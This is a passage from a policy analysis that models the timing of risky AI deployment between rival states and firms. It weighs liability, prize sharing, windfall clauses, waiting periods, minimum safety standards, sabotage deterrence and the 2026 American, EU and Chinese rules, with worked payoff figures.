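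A government can impose liability on its own companies, but no court can impose it on two rival governments. The rivals could place assets with a custodian in a third country, but they would still need to agree on who certifies systems and what counts as a violation. Tan acknowledges that no state could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that a state expecting total dominance might accept losing its deposit. Liability is therefore more useful for limited failures, after which both sides still exist and can pay.

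One country could reduce the risk at the first deployment by acting alone, but this could lower its own expected payoff. In the running example, suppose A's developers lose 200 from a failure instead of 100, while B's losses stay the same. A now prefers going first only once the risk is below 21%, so B can wait until just before then. B then deploys first, at a risk of 21% instead of 30%. B's expected payoff rises from 31 to 42, and A's falls from 31 to 27.

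### Sharing the prize

A share for the second deployer reduces the fear of being beaten. In Tan's model, the harm cancels and the sides are indifferent between going first and second when

(1 − *S*)*pV* − *I* = *SpV*

which gives *S* = ½(1 − *I*/(*pV*)). If a safe system is worth 50, the second deployer needs 37.5% of the prize. Tan calculates the share that prevents a rush at any value below the joint break-even point of 262.5:

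*S* = (1 − *p*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*)

The required share is 100/210, or about 48%. At 50%, both sides receive the same prize but only the first bears the deployment cost, so each would rather go second. The safe range between a rush and a standoff is narrow, and it shrinks as the possible harm grows. With a harm of 5,000, the required share is 49.8%.

Tan recommends erring on the high side because too much delay is less dangerous than a catastrophe. That is reasonable when the harm is global, but it can waste most of the benefit of sharing when the harm is private. In the running example, a successful first deployer gets 100 and its rival 30. Suppose the first now transfers part of its gain to the second:

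| Transfer after a success | First and second deployers' payoffs | Risk at the first deployment | Expected payoff of both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 30 | 30% | 61.7 |
| 20 | 80 and 50 | 16% | 71.3 |
| 29 | 71 and 59 | 7% | 69.4 |
| 35 | 65 and 65 | below 7% | 62.8 |

With an equal split, the race becomes a war of attrition. If both sides randomly choose how long to wait, the first deployment comes about 16 months after the first deployer's best date, and their combined payoff is almost as low as in the original race.

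Choi and colleagues suggest supporting open-weight models to reduce the first deployer's advantage, but such a policy can reduce it too much. With identical designs and equal periods, the paper's formulas imply that the ideal share for the first deployer is 1/(2*b*²), where *b* is the accuracy of the test. This share is 62% for a test that is 90% accurate. If policy cuts it to 55%, neither firm deploys early when the risk is between 22.5% and 23.6%, although an early trial would benefit them jointly.

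Tan proposes a *windfall clause*, a treaty that redistributes the gains after one side succeeds. Such a promise is hardest to believe when it matters most, because a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to pay and the loser couldn't force it to. In the example with a prize of 50, a promise of half prevents the rush only if both sides think there is at least a 75% chance that the winner will pay. A side that plans to break its own promise would go second only if it expected to get 75% of the prize by doing so, which is more than the promised half.

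The winner's promise is more credible if the winner gives something up before deploying, such as money held abroad or computing equipment under the rival's control. Handing over the model's weights would be harder to reverse, but it would let the rival deploy too.

A government may care less about money than about its security. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could reassure countries that fear its lead, for example by writing respect for sovereignty into its models' specifications, using hardware that prevents certain capabilities, and controlling how officials use AI internally. If rivals believed in these limits, they would fear coming second less, even without a payment.

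### Waiting periods

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that trying to slow a race by requiring a wait between finishing a system and releasing it makes matters worse. In Qi's model, two firms' systems become better and safer with development time, and the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. Each firm must announce that its system is finished and then wait to release it. The firm can't develop the system further during the wait, just as a drug company may not change a drug under review. Qi concludes that firms will announce earlier, by the full length of the wait, and so release worse systems on the same date as they would have without it.

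Qi's own payoffs don't support this conclusion. The wait delays both firms' rewards equally, so it doesn't change whether going first or second is better. The firms therefore announce when they would otherwise have released, and release the same system later.

If development can continue during the wait between announcement and release, Qi expects later and safer releases. But if an announcement is only a notice, a firm can announce before the system is finished and still release on the original date. Early announcements are then harmless, and the wait has no effect unless it is longer than the time the firms would have spent on development anyway.

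The following figures use Qi's main example, in which quality runs from 0 to 1, harm is (1 − quality)², and the unit of time is arbitrary:

| Rule | Release date | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Wait of 0.19, development frozen, Qi's conclusion | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Wait of 0.19, development frozen, from Qi's payoffs | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Wait of 0.19, development continues, from Qi's payoffs | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
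| Best minimum standard | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.005 |

Qi's concern is more convincing if the wait applies to only one side. In the running example, a side with a six-month lead in safety work deploys just before its rival would, at a 24% risk. If only the leader has to freeze its system 30 days before deployment, it must stop safety work earlier to still deploy first, and the risk rises to about 25%. With a 90-day freeze, the risk is about 27%. To offset the increase, reviewers would need to catch only about 4% of unsafe systems during the 30-day freeze, or about 10% during the 90-day freeze.

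When each side wants the other to deploy first, a waiting period doesn't make either more willing to go first. It can even prolong the standoff if the second deployer can use the first one's wait to study and copy its system.

### Minimum safety standards

A minimum standard prohibits deployment until a system is good enough, so a developer gains nothing by stopping work early. In Qi's model, any standard between the racing level and the social optimum improves welfare, and the right one achieves the optimum. A tax equal to the harm does less, moving the release only from 0.38 to 0.78, because each firm still wants the larger market share.

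Qi assumes the regulator can measure quality perfectly, which real regulators can't. Qi points out that a standard may act as a delay instead if regulators can't define it precisely. A standard can also prohibit a limited trial that would have revealed more than further testing, which is a serious drawback when both sides are already reluctant to go first.

Even a perfect standard can cause a rush on the day that both sides meet it. Suppose A and B may not deploy until the risk is 8%. In the running example, going first is then worth 50.7 and going second 19.8. If deploying at the same moment is worth 0 to each, and nothing determines who goes first, the earlier model of simultaneous attempts gives a 44% chance that both deploy at once. Each side's expected payoff is then 19.8, compared with 30.8 in the original race, where they deploy at a much higher risk. If the coin toss considered earlier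 decided who went first, and the loser held back, each side's expected payoff would be 35.2. A standard therefore works better with a rule about who deploys first, and two states would need a way to enforce both the standard and the rule.

### Threats to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will disable a rival's AI project before it can give that rival a monopoly on power. They call the resulting deterrence *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. The methods range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

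The threat lowers the payoff of trying to go first. In Tan's example, if a safe system is worth 300, a state that deploys without interference has an expected payoff of 130. If its rival disables the project before it does any good or harm, the state loses the 10 it invested. A state that cares only about these payoffs will hold back if its project has a more than 93% chance of being disabled. Fear of further attacks would lower that threshold.

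Sabotage also gives a state an alternative to rushing. When a safe system is worth 50 and the rival is about to deploy, deploying first is worth −70 and doing nothing is worth −100. An attack with a 90% chance of success leaves an expected loss of 10 from the rival's deployment. Even if retaliation adds a loss of 20, attacking is worth −30, which is better than either alternative.

But a state may then rush to attack. Suppose it isn't sure that a rival's project is dangerous, and could wait a year to find out. If an attack would still have a 90% chance of success by then, the state should wait. If the rival is strengthening its defences and the chance will fall to 50%, attacking now is better if the probability that the project is dangerous is above one third. The rival has a reason to hide its work or deploy before an attack.

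*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a regime is stable only if each side can both see enough of the other's work and sabotage it. Better defences can therefore destabilise the regime. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes remains. Secretly poisoning the training of a rival's model could also lead the rival to deploy a less safe system, which might harm both sides.

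If both sides already prefer to go second, the threat of sabotage makes each even less willing to run the first trial. Exempting limited deployments from sabotage could reduce this effect, but only if both sides can tell a trial from an attempt to win.

### The rules of 2026 as timing measures

The main American measure affects release more than deployment. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to models with certain cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing. Developers can keep working on a model during the 30 days, so they can avoid most of the delay by offering access earlier. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security,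 Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider allowing for the period in their release schedules.

Practice has been stricter than the order suggests. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under government pressure, first released GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations. Stratfor warns that such limits could help Chinese competitors, as a delay on one side of a race would. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it is unclear which models the framework covers. Without knowing the terms, a rival can't be reassured by the restrictions.

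In June, the government also applied export controls to Anthropic models that were already in use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the decision as arbitrary because it followed no agreed threshold for danger. The possibility of a forced withdrawal makes an early release less valuable. But if the chance of withdrawal doesn't depend on how safe the system is, spending longer on safety does little to protect a developer from it.

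The EU's AI Act is closer to a minimum standard. According to Qi, it requires high-risk systems to pass an assessment before entering the market and sets rules on adversarial testing and incident reporting for the largest general-purpose models. These requirements can postpone sales in Europe, but a developer may release elsewhere first. Delays in writing the technical standards also make it harder for developers to know what they must achieve. Choi and colleagues add that the European Commission has proposed postponing parts of the Act until 2027, partly because international competition makes regulation difficult.

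China has required generative AI services to pass a security assessment before deployment since August 2023. Qi treats this requirement as an example of a mandatory delay during which the system is frozen, but doesn't measure the requirement's effect on quality.

The American and Chinese reviews both focus on release to users, so they do little to restrain a government that uses a system in secret. If the reviews delay release while internal use continues, a rival may also take longer to learn what the other side has.
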